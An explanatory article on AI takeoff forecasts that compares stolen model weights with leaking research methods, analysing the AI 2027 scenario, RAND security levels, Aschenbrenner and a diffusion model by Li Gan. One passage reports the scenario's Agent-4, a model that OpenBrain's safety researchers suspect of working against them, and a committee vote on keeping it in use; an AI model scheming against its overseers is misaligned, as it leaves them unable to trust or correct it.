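# Stolen model weights and leaking research methods in AI takeoff forecasts

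## What a lagging AI developer can take from the leader

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, so that progress that once took years takes months. Forecasts of a takeoff usually include a leading developer and at least one rival. They need an estimate of how far behind the rival is, because a leader with a close rival has little time to stop and check what it is building. Part of making that estimate is working out how far behind a rival would be six months after stealing the best model, and whether the gap would change if the rival also kept learning how the leader builds its next models.

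A rival that copied the model and then did nothing with it would be six months behind, but a serious rival would use the stolen model for research and train successors to it. Its progress would depend partly on what else it gets from the leader and partly on how much computing power it owns.

Much of the argument about what a lagging developer can take from the leader draws on AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. Alexander recounts in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo left OpenAI in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it. The scenario runs month by month from mid-2025 to two alternative endings, and research supplements give the reasoning behind its numbers. In mid-2026, the fictional Chinese company DeepCent trails the best models of OpenBrain, the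 leading American company, by about six months. Chinese intelligence steals one of OpenBrain's best models, Agent-2, in early 2027, and DeepCent receives a copy. Kokotajlo and his coauthors explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. Their *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that their timelines have become slightly shorter.

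In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, Lifland says the team tried to get the story's most important points right and then had to fill in many details that it thought individually unlikely. The theft of a specific model in a given month is presumably one of those details. The general idea that theft helps China keep up is harder to set aside, since in Lifland's summary the theft is the reason China is only a few months behind when OpenBrain has to decide whether to slow down.

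### Weights, insights and distillation

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American policy institute RAND, describes a model's weights as the numbers learned in training that encode its core capabilities. For a frontier model, they fill a file terabytes in size. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By 2024, running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Someone who has the file needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, to use it. A thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

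A stolen copy contains the weights from the day of the theft. In AI 2027, OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, so any copy is slightly out of date within a day.

An algorithmic insight is a different sort of possession. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define it as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. (AI 2027 has "algorithmic secrets" for the same thing.) They sort insights by the stage of a model's life at which they apply:

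- Training insights change how a developer builds the base model. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is one: it processes a text through a mechanism called attention instead of working through it step by step, which suits hardware that does many calculations in parallel.
- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer.
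- Inference insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or more capable in use. In speculative decoding a small model drafts the text and a large one checks it, so that the answer arrives sooner.

The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation, but excludes chips, raw data, the weights and anything already public. What remains ranges from a prompting trick that takes a few sentences to explain to a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. Size is a poor guide to value. Experts at the workshop behind the study said that something as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak in a casual conversation at a party.

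Distillation lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's abilities without its weights or the methods used to build it. The developer sends questions to the stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Developers also do this with their own models to get cheaper versions. Unlike a developer that steals weights, a follower using distillation must supply its own architecture and pay for its own training, and it can copy only from a model whose outputs it can see. That last limit would matter a lot in a takeoff, because the leader may not release its best models. AI 2027 has OpenBrain keep Agent-2 in-house, and says in its summary that the public is months behind the companies' internal capabilities even today, so a follower would be learning from a model the leader had already surpassed.

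### A stock and a flow

A rival that steals a snapshot of the leader's model weights gets the model's full capability as soon as it can run the file, but this is a one-time gain, and the copy falls further behind with every improvement the leader makes. Leakage is the continuing movement of algorithmic insights from leader to follower, through spies, staff who change jobs, publication or careless talk. A leaked insight gives the follower no immediate capability, but the follower can build it into its next model, and if the channel stays open, it will get more insights for later models.

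Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They argue that stolen weights give immediate capability, while an insight gives a "generative advantage" because its new owner can apply it to several generations of models. In their example, an adversary that obtained the core techniques of human feedback training before anyone described them publicly would have had no new model to deploy, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. The advantage depends on the adversary having enough chips, data and engineers to use the insight. A group without them could still run a stolen model if it had enough computing power for that, but might be able to do nothing with a stolen training method except sell it.

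Stealing weights and leaking research methods overlap. A single stolen insight is also a one-off gain, and it loses value over weeks or years as the field replaces it or others discover it independently. Leakage is distinct because it keeps supplying new insights, so a spy who sends home one good idea and then gets caught has delivered something closer to a one-time theft of weights. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so stealing a model can leak some research too.

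### Measuring a lead

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, which puts hardware and algorithms on one scale. A training method that reaches the same performance with half the computation doubles a developer's effective compute on the same hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly threefold a year. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so the two together increase effective compute about fifteenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about two-fifths of that growth, close to the working assumption in AI 2027 that they account for about half of AI progress. On these figures, a follower that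 received every algorithm immediately but added no chips would still fall behind the leader by a factor of five in effective compute each year.

The AI R&D progress multiplier measures how much AI systems speed up algorithmic progress. In AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, which means it makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI help as it would in 1.5 weeks without. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the multiplier more precisely by comparing two versions of the leading project, one that uses AI in its research and one that is not allowed to. Neither version can significantly scale up its computing power.

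The multiplier includes time spent waiting, so it is much lower than the speed of the AI systems would suggest. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI coders better than any human could speed up the writing of research code about 100-fold but algorithmic progress only about fivefold, because experiments still have to run and researchers still have to interpret them and decide what to try next. Their estimates rise to 25 for an AI that matches the best human researcher at much greater speed and 2,000 for superintelligence. They acknowledge that these figures rest substantially on intuitive judgment.

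The multiplier also doesn't apply to AI progress as a whole. When OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10, the company is still getting new chips at the ordinary rate, and AI 2027 estimates that overall progress speeds up by a factor of about 5.

A stolen model is more useful to a rival once it can speed up research. In the scenario, the worst thing an American company could lose up to early 2025 was its algorithmic secrets. A year later, Agent-1, the predecessor of Agent-2, is useful enough in research that stealing its weights could raise China's research speed by nearly 50%. From then on, a stolen model can partly substitute for leaked research methods, because the thief can use it to find insights of its own.

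There are two ways to say how far behind the thief then is, and they come apart badly in a takeoff. Calendar lag is how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. The progress gap is the same distance in years of algorithmic progress, counted at the pace of human researchers without AI help. If the calendar lag is $L$ and the leader's multiplier at time $s$ is $m(s)$, the progress gap at time $t$ is

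$$G(t) = \int_{t-L}^{t} m(s)\,ds$$

or, more simply, the lag times the leader's average multiplier over that stretch. Suppose a follower always stays exactly two months behind. While the leader's researchers work without AI, the progress gap is two months as well. Once the leader has spent two months at a multiplier of 10, the gap is 20 months. At a multiplier of 50 it is 100 months, a little over eight years. The follower has not slowed down at any point. It has in fact sped up a great deal, because holding a constant lag means repeating the leader's whole acceleration two months later. To hold the progress gap at two months against a leader running at 10, it would have to trail by only about six days.

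So a developer "two months behind" can be nearly level with the leader or far behind it. The summary of AI 2027 makes a similar point about the public, for whom a delay of a few months becomes a huge difference in capability once AI systems are doing the research. But the progress gap can also overstate the leader's advantage, since a year of research does not always produce the same improvement. AI 2027 gives an example in which the cost of training a GPT-4-class model halves every year under human researchers, and the multiplier then jumps to 100. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times in total before the research ran into diminishing returns and physical limits. A follower eight years behind on paper might be much closer in practice if the leader had spent most of those years up against such limits.

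### RAND's five security levels

How much a rival can take, and for how long, depends on the leader's security. A 2024 RAND report defined five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker, and AI 2027 uses the same scale.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers on opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
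| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state cyber forces | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The most capable states can mount $10 million operations more than a hundred times a year, so a company below SL4 is exposed to a foreign intelligence service's routine work. A company can also have different security levels for different assets, so the literature labels security for weights (WSL) and insights (ISL, or SSL in AI 2027) separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Most state operations to steal the weights would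 fail against such a developer, but a disgruntled employee could still take the methods for building the next model.

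## How AI 2027 uses a stolen model to close the gap

In AI 2027, DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 but only two months behind by August 2027, when AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research. The scenario treats the theft of Agent-2 between those dates as the main reason DeepCent stays so close. OpenBrain was using Agent-2 to do AI research, so a rival that copied the model's weights could use it for its own research.

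Spies also help DeepCent by sending research methods to Beijing before and after the theft, but the scenario is much vaguer about how much those methods narrow the gap.

| Date | DeepCent's position | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About six months behind | Methods leak steadily, but DeepCent has no stolen model |
| February 2027 | Holds a copy of OpenBrain's best model | Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2 |
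| August 2027 | Two months behind | China has the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, and loses its last spy |
| September and October 2027 | Two months behind | No new theft or leak |
| November 2027, race ending | Three months behind | No new theft or leak |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | About level | OpenBrain has gone back to a weaker model |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Close behind | OpenBrain has taken over its American rivals' chips |

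The story splits in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, a model that OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect of working against them. OpenBrain keeps using it in the race ending and stops in the slowdown ending.

### Six months behind

The six-month figure seems to count from when OpenBrain had a comparable model in the lab, which would make it larger than the gap between public releases. A footnote compares this to a real case, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1, a competitive model. Kokotajlo and his coauthors think the true gap was wider than a month, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and presumably had something about as good as R1 well before o1's launch.

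AI 2027 attributes DeepCent's lag to a shortage of chips and to China's weaker models, which are causing it to fall behind on algorithms. The case for stealing a model starts with the second reason. Once models help with research, a developer with a weaker model finds fewer improvements and falls further behind with each new model. By early 2026, OpenBrain is already using Agent-1 for research, and its competitors have nothing as useful.

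The Chinese government responds by starting to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. The country's AI companies share ideas, then model weights by the end of the year. Sharing stops them from duplicating one another's work, but it can't give any of them a model as good as Agent-1, because none of them has one.

### Steal Agent-1 now, or wait

China's intelligence agencies therefore plan to steal OpenBrain's weights. Their cyberforce thinks it can succeed with the help of spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security. The leadership can steal Agent-1 immediately, or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain's defences improving too much. It decides to wait, and China later steals Agent-2.

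A rough calculation with the scenario's own figures suggests that waiting to steal Agent-2 was a reasonable gamble. If a stolen Agent-1 had made Chinese algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast from July 2026, it would have added about six and a half months of progress by August 2027, measured at the pace of researchers working without AI. A stolen Agent-2 that made progress three times as fast from February 2027 would have added twelve months by the same date. Even if the early theft was certain to work, waiting was the better choice as long as the later theft had slightly more than an even chance of success.

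The estimate is fragile because it assumes that neither model would improve after being stolen. OpenBrain keeps improving Agent-1, and by January 2027 the latest version doubles the pace of OpenBrain's research. Stealing Agent-1 early looks much better if Chinese engineers could have made the same improvements to their copy. On the other hand, DeepCent later makes large improvements to Agent-2, which favours waiting. China has to choose between the two models only because AI 2027 assumes that a second theft would probably fail.

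### A model as a research staff

By January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and carrying out experiments. Its research taste, meaning its judgement of which experiments to run and what to learn from them, is weaker, at the level of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist. Each human researcher at OpenBrain now manages a team of AIs, and the company makes algorithmic progress three times as fast as it would without AI help.

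With stolen weights, DeepCent can run as many copies of Agent-2 as its chips allow and set them all to work on the next model, whereas persuading an OpenBrain engineer to defect would add only one engineer. This is why AI 2027 estimates that a stolen Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%, about the same boost that OpenBrain was getting from it. AI 2027 doesn't explain why it says "nearly", but one likely reason is that China already had some help from weaker models, including a freely downloadable one that matched OpenBrain's previous public release. Agent-2 offers a much larger boost.

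Stealing the weights also saves DeepCent from repeating some of OpenBrain's spending on training data. OpenBrain pays people to record themselves working through long tasks, then trains on the recordings. AI 2027 estimates in a footnote that this costs about $4 billion a year, for the equivalent of 20,000 full-time workers. A spy could describe the programme in a few sentences, but without the weights DeepCent would still need the money and the workers to reproduce its results.

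DeepCent first uses the stolen model, Agent-2, for research labour that makes up for its weaker hardware. Its chips are of several makes and lower average quality, so they are hard to connect and its training software is complicated and prone to failure. Kokotajlo and his coauthors think most of these problems can be solved with effort and testing, which Agent-2 can supply. Within about a month, DeepCent is using its hardware almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs, though it still has only about half of OpenBrain's computing power.

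In AI 2027, methods have been leaking to China for years, but DeepCent is still six months behind OpenBrain and losing ground. A stolen model briefly brings DeepCent level and speeds up its own discoveries. Theft may matter most when the leader's advantage is having better AI models doing its research, because those models are the only part of a research programme that a thief can copy in full.

The trailing American companies in AI 2027 are something like a control group, because they have no stolen weights. In July 2027 they release models that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, which puts them about six months behind. Some of OpenBrain's research methods have probably leaked to them, since its employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. So in the scenario, a developer with leaked methods but no stolen model is roughly six months behind,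 as DeepCent was in 2026, and adding a stolen model cuts the gap to two months.

The comparison is some evidence of what the theft is worth, but it makes the stolen model look somewhat more valuable than it is. The American figure is for released products, and AI 2027 assumes a delay of a few months between a result in the lab and a release, so these companies may be closer to OpenBrain than they look. The average one also probably has fewer chips than DeepCent. Most importantly, the same people chose both numbers. In its late 2025 section, AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, and a six-month lag in July 2027 is the middle of that range. The comparison therefore shows that the scenario is consistent about what a theft is worth, but not that the estimate is right.

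### Why the copy ages

On the day of the theft, DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain's best model falls to almost nothing. The two-month gap in August therefore opens after the theft, and OpenBrain starts pulling ahead again immediately. It updates Agent-2 every day with data from the previous day's version, and by March three huge datacentres are running copies of the model to generate more data.

A few weeks after the theft, OpenBrain uses thousands of these copies to help make two larger advances. The first is a way for a model to reason by feeding its internal numerical state directly back into itself. Earlier models worked through long problems by writing notes to themselves in words, which hold very little information, and the new method could carry more than a thousand times as much. The second advance is a training loop. OpenBrain uses a lot of computing power to get unusually good answers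 from a model, for instance by letting it think for longer or by running many copies and keeping the best result. It then trains the model to produce answers of that quality quickly, and repeats the process with the improved model.

These advances produce Agent-3, which codes better than any human. It raises OpenBrain's multiplier to 4 in March, and the multiplier reaches 10 by June. The copy of Agent-2 stolen in February has neither advance. DeepCent can use it to look for them, but OpenBrain has a head start and more chips to search with.

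By August, DeepCent has trained its copy of Agent-2 further, and its multiplier has reached 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June. That fits the statement that DeepCent is two months behind. But OpenBrain's multiplier has since risen to 25. In AI 2027, DeepCent progresses at half the American pace, mainly because it has too few chips, and the gap is more likely to grow than shrink. Some Chinese officials want to try stealing the weights again. Otherwise, according to the scenario, "they will have to train their own models from now on."

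### The spies who were there all along

AI 2027 includes leakage at every stage before August 2027, so the rest of DeepCent's progress, beyond what it gained from the February snapshot, was not entirely its own work.

In its mid-2026 section, AI 2027 mentions China's "constant low-level poaching of algorithmic secrets" and contrasts it with stealing the weights, which is much harder. A note on the theft suggests that by early 2027 Chinese intelligence would have had access to OpenBrain for years, and would probably have been keeping up to date on its algorithmic secrets and occasionally taking code. Code and secrets are easier to get than weights, and their loss is harder to detect.

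After the theft, the American government concentrates on protecting the weights, and by May 2027 its officials are satisfied with their security. They worry more about research methods, because an employee could pass on many of them in conversation. They give everyone who works on OpenBrain's models two months to get a security clearance. Some foreigners, people with suspect politics and employees sympathetic to AI safety lose their places on the project. One spy, who is not a Chinese national, remains. A footnote lists possible motives: blackmail, sympathy with the Chinese Communist Party, or a mistaken belief that the secrets are going to another country or organisation. The government catches the spy in August, after it starts wiretapping OpenBrain's staff.

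By then China has learned what Agent-3 can do and how OpenBrain designed it. It also has the plans for Agent-4, which OpenBrain doesn't have running until September. Chinese researchers are therefore hardly behind in what they learn through this channel. They couldn't have learned OpenBrain's plans from a February copy of Agent-2.

DeepCent enters the autumn with an improved version of a six-month-old American model and leaked information about the designs of the two models that followed it. AI 2027 gives figures for how a stolen model affects research speed, but it gives none for the leaked designs and doesn't say what DeepCent did with them. It says the espionage won China "some algorithmic secrets", which makes them sound like a minor addition.

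The timing suggests that the leaked design of Agent-3 may have helped DeepCent keep pace. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 3 in January to 10 in June. DeepCent had its copy of Agent-2 running well by about the end of March and reached 10 in August, so it made the same progress from the same model in about the same time, with about half the computing power. Going second may explain some of this, since it is easier to find something when one knows that it exists. DeepCent could also in principle have trained on the answers of Agent-3-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of Agent-3 that OpenBrain released in July, although the scenario doesn't mention this. But the leaked design is the obvious candidate. If the government had caught the last spy in March, DeepCent might well have been further behind by August.

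AI 2027 combines a single model theft with years of leaking research methods and attributes most of the result to the theft, so its forecast does not isolate what a stolen snapshot can do.

### If the secrets were leaking, why was DeepCent behind?

In AI 2027, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and falling behind on algorithms in particular. This is odd, because if Chinese spies really did keep up with OpenBrain's secrets before 2027, DeepCent knew more or less what OpenBrain knew.

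AI 2027 gives the most support to the chip shortage as an explanation, describing DeepCent as doing "very impressive work with limited compute". A developer may know a better training method but lack the hardware to use it at the same scale. On that reading, DeepCent had already gained most of what it could from leakage.

Delay in using leaked methods could also explain some of the gap. A leaked method doesn't affect a company's models until its engineers have understood it, made it work on their own systems and trained a model with it. DeepCent could hear about every discovery in the week OpenBrain made it and still be several months late with each model. This delay might also reconcile the two statements about algorithms, if China knew the latest secrets but was behind in using them.

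Leakage may instead have already cut DeepCent's lag to six months. Without spies, DeepCent might have been a year or more behind. AI 2027 never describes a China without leakage, so we can't rule this out. If it is right, the theft of Agent-2 would look less exceptional than it does in the story.

The two passages may not have been meant to fit together this closely. The remark about years of espionage comes in a note explaining why the theft is plausible, and AI 2027 hedges it with "probably".

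AI 2027 doesn't treat leaked methods as enough by themselves. In its scenario, Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American AI companies, but Russia gets little out of them because it has no notable AI project to use them in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made a similar point about adversaries without chips, data or engineers. DeepCent has all three, though it has fewer chips than it would like, so the Russian case doesn't settle how much China gained.

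### After August 2027

From late August on, DeepCent has no spy in OpenBrain and no newer model than its improved Agent-2. But it stays two months behind through September and October, while OpenBrain's multiplier climbs from 25 to about 50. To hold that gap, DeepCent would have to speed up just as much, and it was supposed to be moving at half the pace. The plans for Agent-4 may have helped it keep up for a while, or AI 2027 may have rounded the gap to the nearest month. The gap that AI 2027 predicted in August would lengthen does so in the race ending, where DeepCent is three months behind by November.

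The two-month gap matters a great deal to the plot. When the safety researchers ask OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4, the counterargument is that DeepCent is only two months behind and a pause could hand China the lead. Other executives and researchers repeat the figure to the oversight committee in October. The committee then splits six to four, and which side wins depends on the ending. If AI 2027 had left DeepCent six months behind, the safety researchers would have had a much easier case to make.

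In the slowdown ending, DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain by December without another theft. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which could speed up research 70-fold, and spends October training a more transparent replacement that manages only 20-fold. OpenBrain's models don't match the October version of Agent-4 until January. A competitor two months behind would catch up in about that time by continuing its own research.

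By February 2028, each side has secured its systems so heavily that neither can steal much from the other, and AIs do all of the research in both countries. OpenBrain has also acquired most of its American rivals' chips, which gives it five times DeepCent's computing power. Its multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, even though American cyberattacks are slowing the Chinese project by 40%. A year after the theft, DeepCent is staying fairly close because of its own AI researchers. Those researchers presumably descend from Agent-2, so a defender of the view in AI 2027 could call this a delayed return on the original theft. That return would be hard to separate from the return on the leaked designs, which went into the same models.

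### Followers in the group's later forecasts

AI 2027 does not appear to derive the gap from its takeoff calculation. As AI 2027 summarises it, the calculation covers a series of milestones, from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, then shortens that time according to how much AI speeds up the work. The summary follows a single project, with no second developer trailing behind and no term for what one developer takes from another. AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, trend extrapolation and expert feedback, so the gaps of six, two and three months are probably judgements informed by those.

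The AI Futures Project has since replaced the model behind its dates with the AI Futures Model, published on 31 December 2025. hapticpaper's *AI Futures Model* (2026), a short news summary, describes it as joining timelines and takeoff speeds in one framework that forecasts when AI will reach particular capability milestones. Readers can change the parameters and see how the dates move. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives headline forecasts from the model for milestones including the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These dates are for the frontier and do not show how far behind the next developer is.

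The same update estimates that events have been moving about 65% as fast as in AI 2027. If the whole scenario slowed to that pace, the theft of Agent-2 would fall in early 2028. But espionage and security need not slow at the same rate as AI progress, so a slower takeoff could equally give companies time to protect their models before they become worth stealing.

The group's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), approaches China differently. It presents a plan that the group recommends but explicitly does not predict, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's writing, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the linchpin of the plan. The scenario starts from a familiar situation in which American officials feel unable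 to slow down because their analysts keep telling them that China would continue.

Under the plan, policy may partly determine how research methods move between developers. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would force AI companies to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. Twyman's *The Good News*, a post on a personal blog, describes full research transparency as the core of the international agreement. If that is accurate, trailing developers would have open access to much of what DeepCent needed a spy to learn.

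Kokotajlo has also asked other people in the field about the lead. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes a talk he gave to about a hundred people, roughly 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked for a show of hands on how many months ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and the typical answer was about three. When he asked how much of that lead the company would give up to proceed more safely, the typical answer was a third. A show of hands is weak evidence, and he asked about rivals in general, without distinguishing a Chinese company with stolen weights from an American one without them. The three-month answer falls between AI 2027's figures of two months for the Chinese company and six months for the American one.

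## The case that leaking methods matter more than stolen models

AI 2027 attributes most of DeepCent's catch-up to the theft of Agent-2 and treats years of leaking research methods as a minor help. Some analysts would reverse that ranking. In their view, a stolen model is a finished product that is already becoming outdated when the thief first runs it, but a follower can keep building models similar to the leader's as long as the leader's methods keep leaking, even in small amounts.

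### What a method is worth once the model is out of date

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast the immediate capability of stolen weights with the "generative advantage" of an insight. They claim only that certain insights are "in some respects" more strategically valuable than any single model.

In one example, an adversary that learned how to train models from human feedback before the method was published could have kept using it, because it isn't tied to a particular language model. A thief who stole the best model of that year would have had a good model only until newer models surpassed it.

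The example also shows that an insight can go years without much use. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the core technique in 2017, applying it to video games and simulated robots. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which used it to make a large language model follow instructions, came out in 2022. An early thief would have had the method to themselves only briefly. For several years after that, everyone could read it, but few had a language model good enough to benefit much from it.

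How much a follower gains from an insight depends partly on its transferability, or how easily it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Human feedback training transfers well. A method for arranging calculations so that a particular chip reads its memory less often may not, and DeepCent would probably have to redo much of the work because it uses a mixture of chips.

The value of a leaked insight to a follower also depends on its shelf life, which lasts until a better technique replaces it or other developers find it themselves, whichever comes first. If a method will stay useful for three years but the follower's own researchers would have found it in four months, the leak has saved four months. A short shelf life is much less of a problem for a follower with a continuing supply of leaked insights, because it can use the next one when the last expires.

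Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The size of the file gives weights some protection. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, the AI 2027 supplement on security, compares the two terabytes a month that a thief would need to move to steal weights with one kilobyte for important secrets. He calls this a difference of about a million times, although by his own figures it is two billion. A company can slow the theft of a huge file by restricting the connections out of its datacentres, but this doesn't work for a kilobyte, which is a paragraph of perhaps 170 words. Dean also estimates that around 1,000 employees at the leading American company could probably reproduce its secrets from memory.

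This makes leakage more likely to continue, but we can't tell from it how much the leaked material is worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately don't estimate the damage from losing any particular insight.

### Ten or a hundred times the computing power

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his essay series on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He argued that stealing GPT-4 "without the underlying recipe" would do little for China, and that American companies were giving the recipe away.

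His number comes from the pace of algorithmic progress. The computing power needed for a given result was falling about threefold a year, and techniques that get better work out of a model added further gains. He expected American companies to be years ahead by default, so if they kept their secrets, the advantage could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He guessed that export controls on Nvidia's chips raised costs for Chinese companies about threefold. America was therefore accepting large commercial losses to impose a handicap about the size of one year's algorithmic progress, while letting the algorithms leak.

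That estimate describes a rival that has been cut off for a long time and has discovered little on its own. At a rate of threefold a year, a tenfold advantage is about two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage is about four. A rival six months behind on methods, which is DeepCent's overall lag in mid-2026, would be at a disadvantage of less than twofold. DeepCent was receiving leaks, while Aschenbrenner was estimating the gap without them, but his figure still depends on how quickly the rival would have made the discoveries itself.

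The other part of his argument doesn't depend on this multiplier. He expected simple scaling to run into a "data wall", the point where a developer runs out of useful text to train on and extra chips don't help. The leading companies were looking for ways past it, including reinforcement learning and artificially generated data. If they succeeded and kept the method secret, China would be stuck however many chips it had, at least until someone else worked out a solution too.

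Aschenbrenner wanted companies to protect their research secrets years before they needed equally strong protection for weights, because he thought they were already developing the breakthroughs that would lead to AGI, while the weights of an AGI didn't yet exist. He predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026, and thought this was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. The prediction is hard to check because a successful leak leaves little public evidence, and a Chinese company that made the same breakthrough independently would look much the same from outside.

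Aschenbrenner made one large exception for the scenario that worried him most, the theft of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, when AI research starts to accelerate itself. China could put the stolen model to work immediately, even if it had been far behind the day before, and America would lose its lead. AI 2027 describes a theft of roughly this kind. In both accounts, secrets matter most at first, and weights become a prize once models can do research. In AI 2027, this change comes quite early, with Agent-1.

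Aschenbrenner's exception applies to the moment of the theft, when the follower catches up. It doesn't cover what happens to the follower over the next year if it gets nothing else.

### Leakage as a steady pull

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by the economist Li Gan, is mainly about whether America and China could keep to an agreement to pause AI development. To work that out, Gan models how quickly a follower catches up with the leader. The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, meaning the transfer of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month.

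In the simplest version, let $D$ be the gap in capability, $\nu$ the leader's speed, $a$ the speed of the follower's own research and $\delta$ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Then

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \nu - a - \delta D$$

As long as the leader is faster than the follower's own research, the gap moves towards a resting value of

$$D^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta}$$

The starting gap doesn't appear in that formula. Gan doesn't discuss theft, but the formula implies that if a follower at the resting gap draws level by stealing the leader's model, and its own research speed stays the same, the gap returns to its previous size. Half of it returns after $\ln 2/\delta$ months. In Gan's main calibration, diffusion closes about 10.6% of the gap a month, so half the benefit of the theft would be gone in six and a half months. Doubling the rate of diffusion, by contrast, halves the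 resting gap for as long as the higher rate lasts. With no diffusion, there is no resting gap, and the follower falls further behind every month.

In the same calibration, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. This is weaker evidence for the leakage view than a measurement would be, because Gan infers the figure from two judgements by the AI Futures Project. It judged that a follower would be four to eight months behind and would need about twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. A follower making steady progress only through its own research would close a six-month lead in six months. If it needs twelve, much of its earlier speed must have come from the leader, and that help fades as the follower runs out of things to learn from the leader.

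The result depends heavily on the size of the lead. In the simple version of the model, diffusion supplied 80% of the follower's progress if the lead is six months, 94% if it is four months, and 58% if it is eight.

AI 2027 attributes China's position mostly to a theft, but the AI Futures Project's own 2026 figures, put through Gan's equation, imply that a follower gets most of its progress from the leader's ideas. These claims aren't strictly inconsistent, because Gan's diffusion term is much broader than espionage and covers any knowledge that reaches the follower, including published research. The 2026 figures also describe a general follower, with no stolen model.

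A defender of AI 2027 would object to keeping $a$ fixed after the theft. Agent-2 is worth stealing because it does research, so stealing it should raise $a$ and shrink the resting gap. Gan's full model includes a similar effect, since the follower's research becomes more productive as its AI improves. But at the same level of capability and on the same date, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. A follower that stole the leader's model and then lost all contact with the leader would briefly be level, then quickly fall behind.

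In AI 2027, DeepCent is slightly behind in August 2027 and moving at half the American pace. The comparison is rough, but much of the disagreement is about whether a follower without leaks would move at roughly an eighth of the leader's speed or half. Gan derives his 13% from the same judgements as his 81%, so it is no better supported.

Other forecasters assume that ideas spread. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, assumes that every developer benefits from algorithmic progress. It acknowledges that this is a simplification, since a leading company may keep some innovations to itself, which could make catch-up substantially slower. It argues that catch-up still happens in the long run unless shared progress stops altogether, but that may be too late for a follower in a takeoff that lasts a year.

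Leakage can also help a follower catch up with the leader, but not overtake it. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer short of computing power to become more efficient: finding better algorithms and data faster than its richer rivals, copying their innovations, or training on material that their models generate. Only the first gives it a chance of taking the lead. In Gan's model, too, diffusion stops when the follower catches up.

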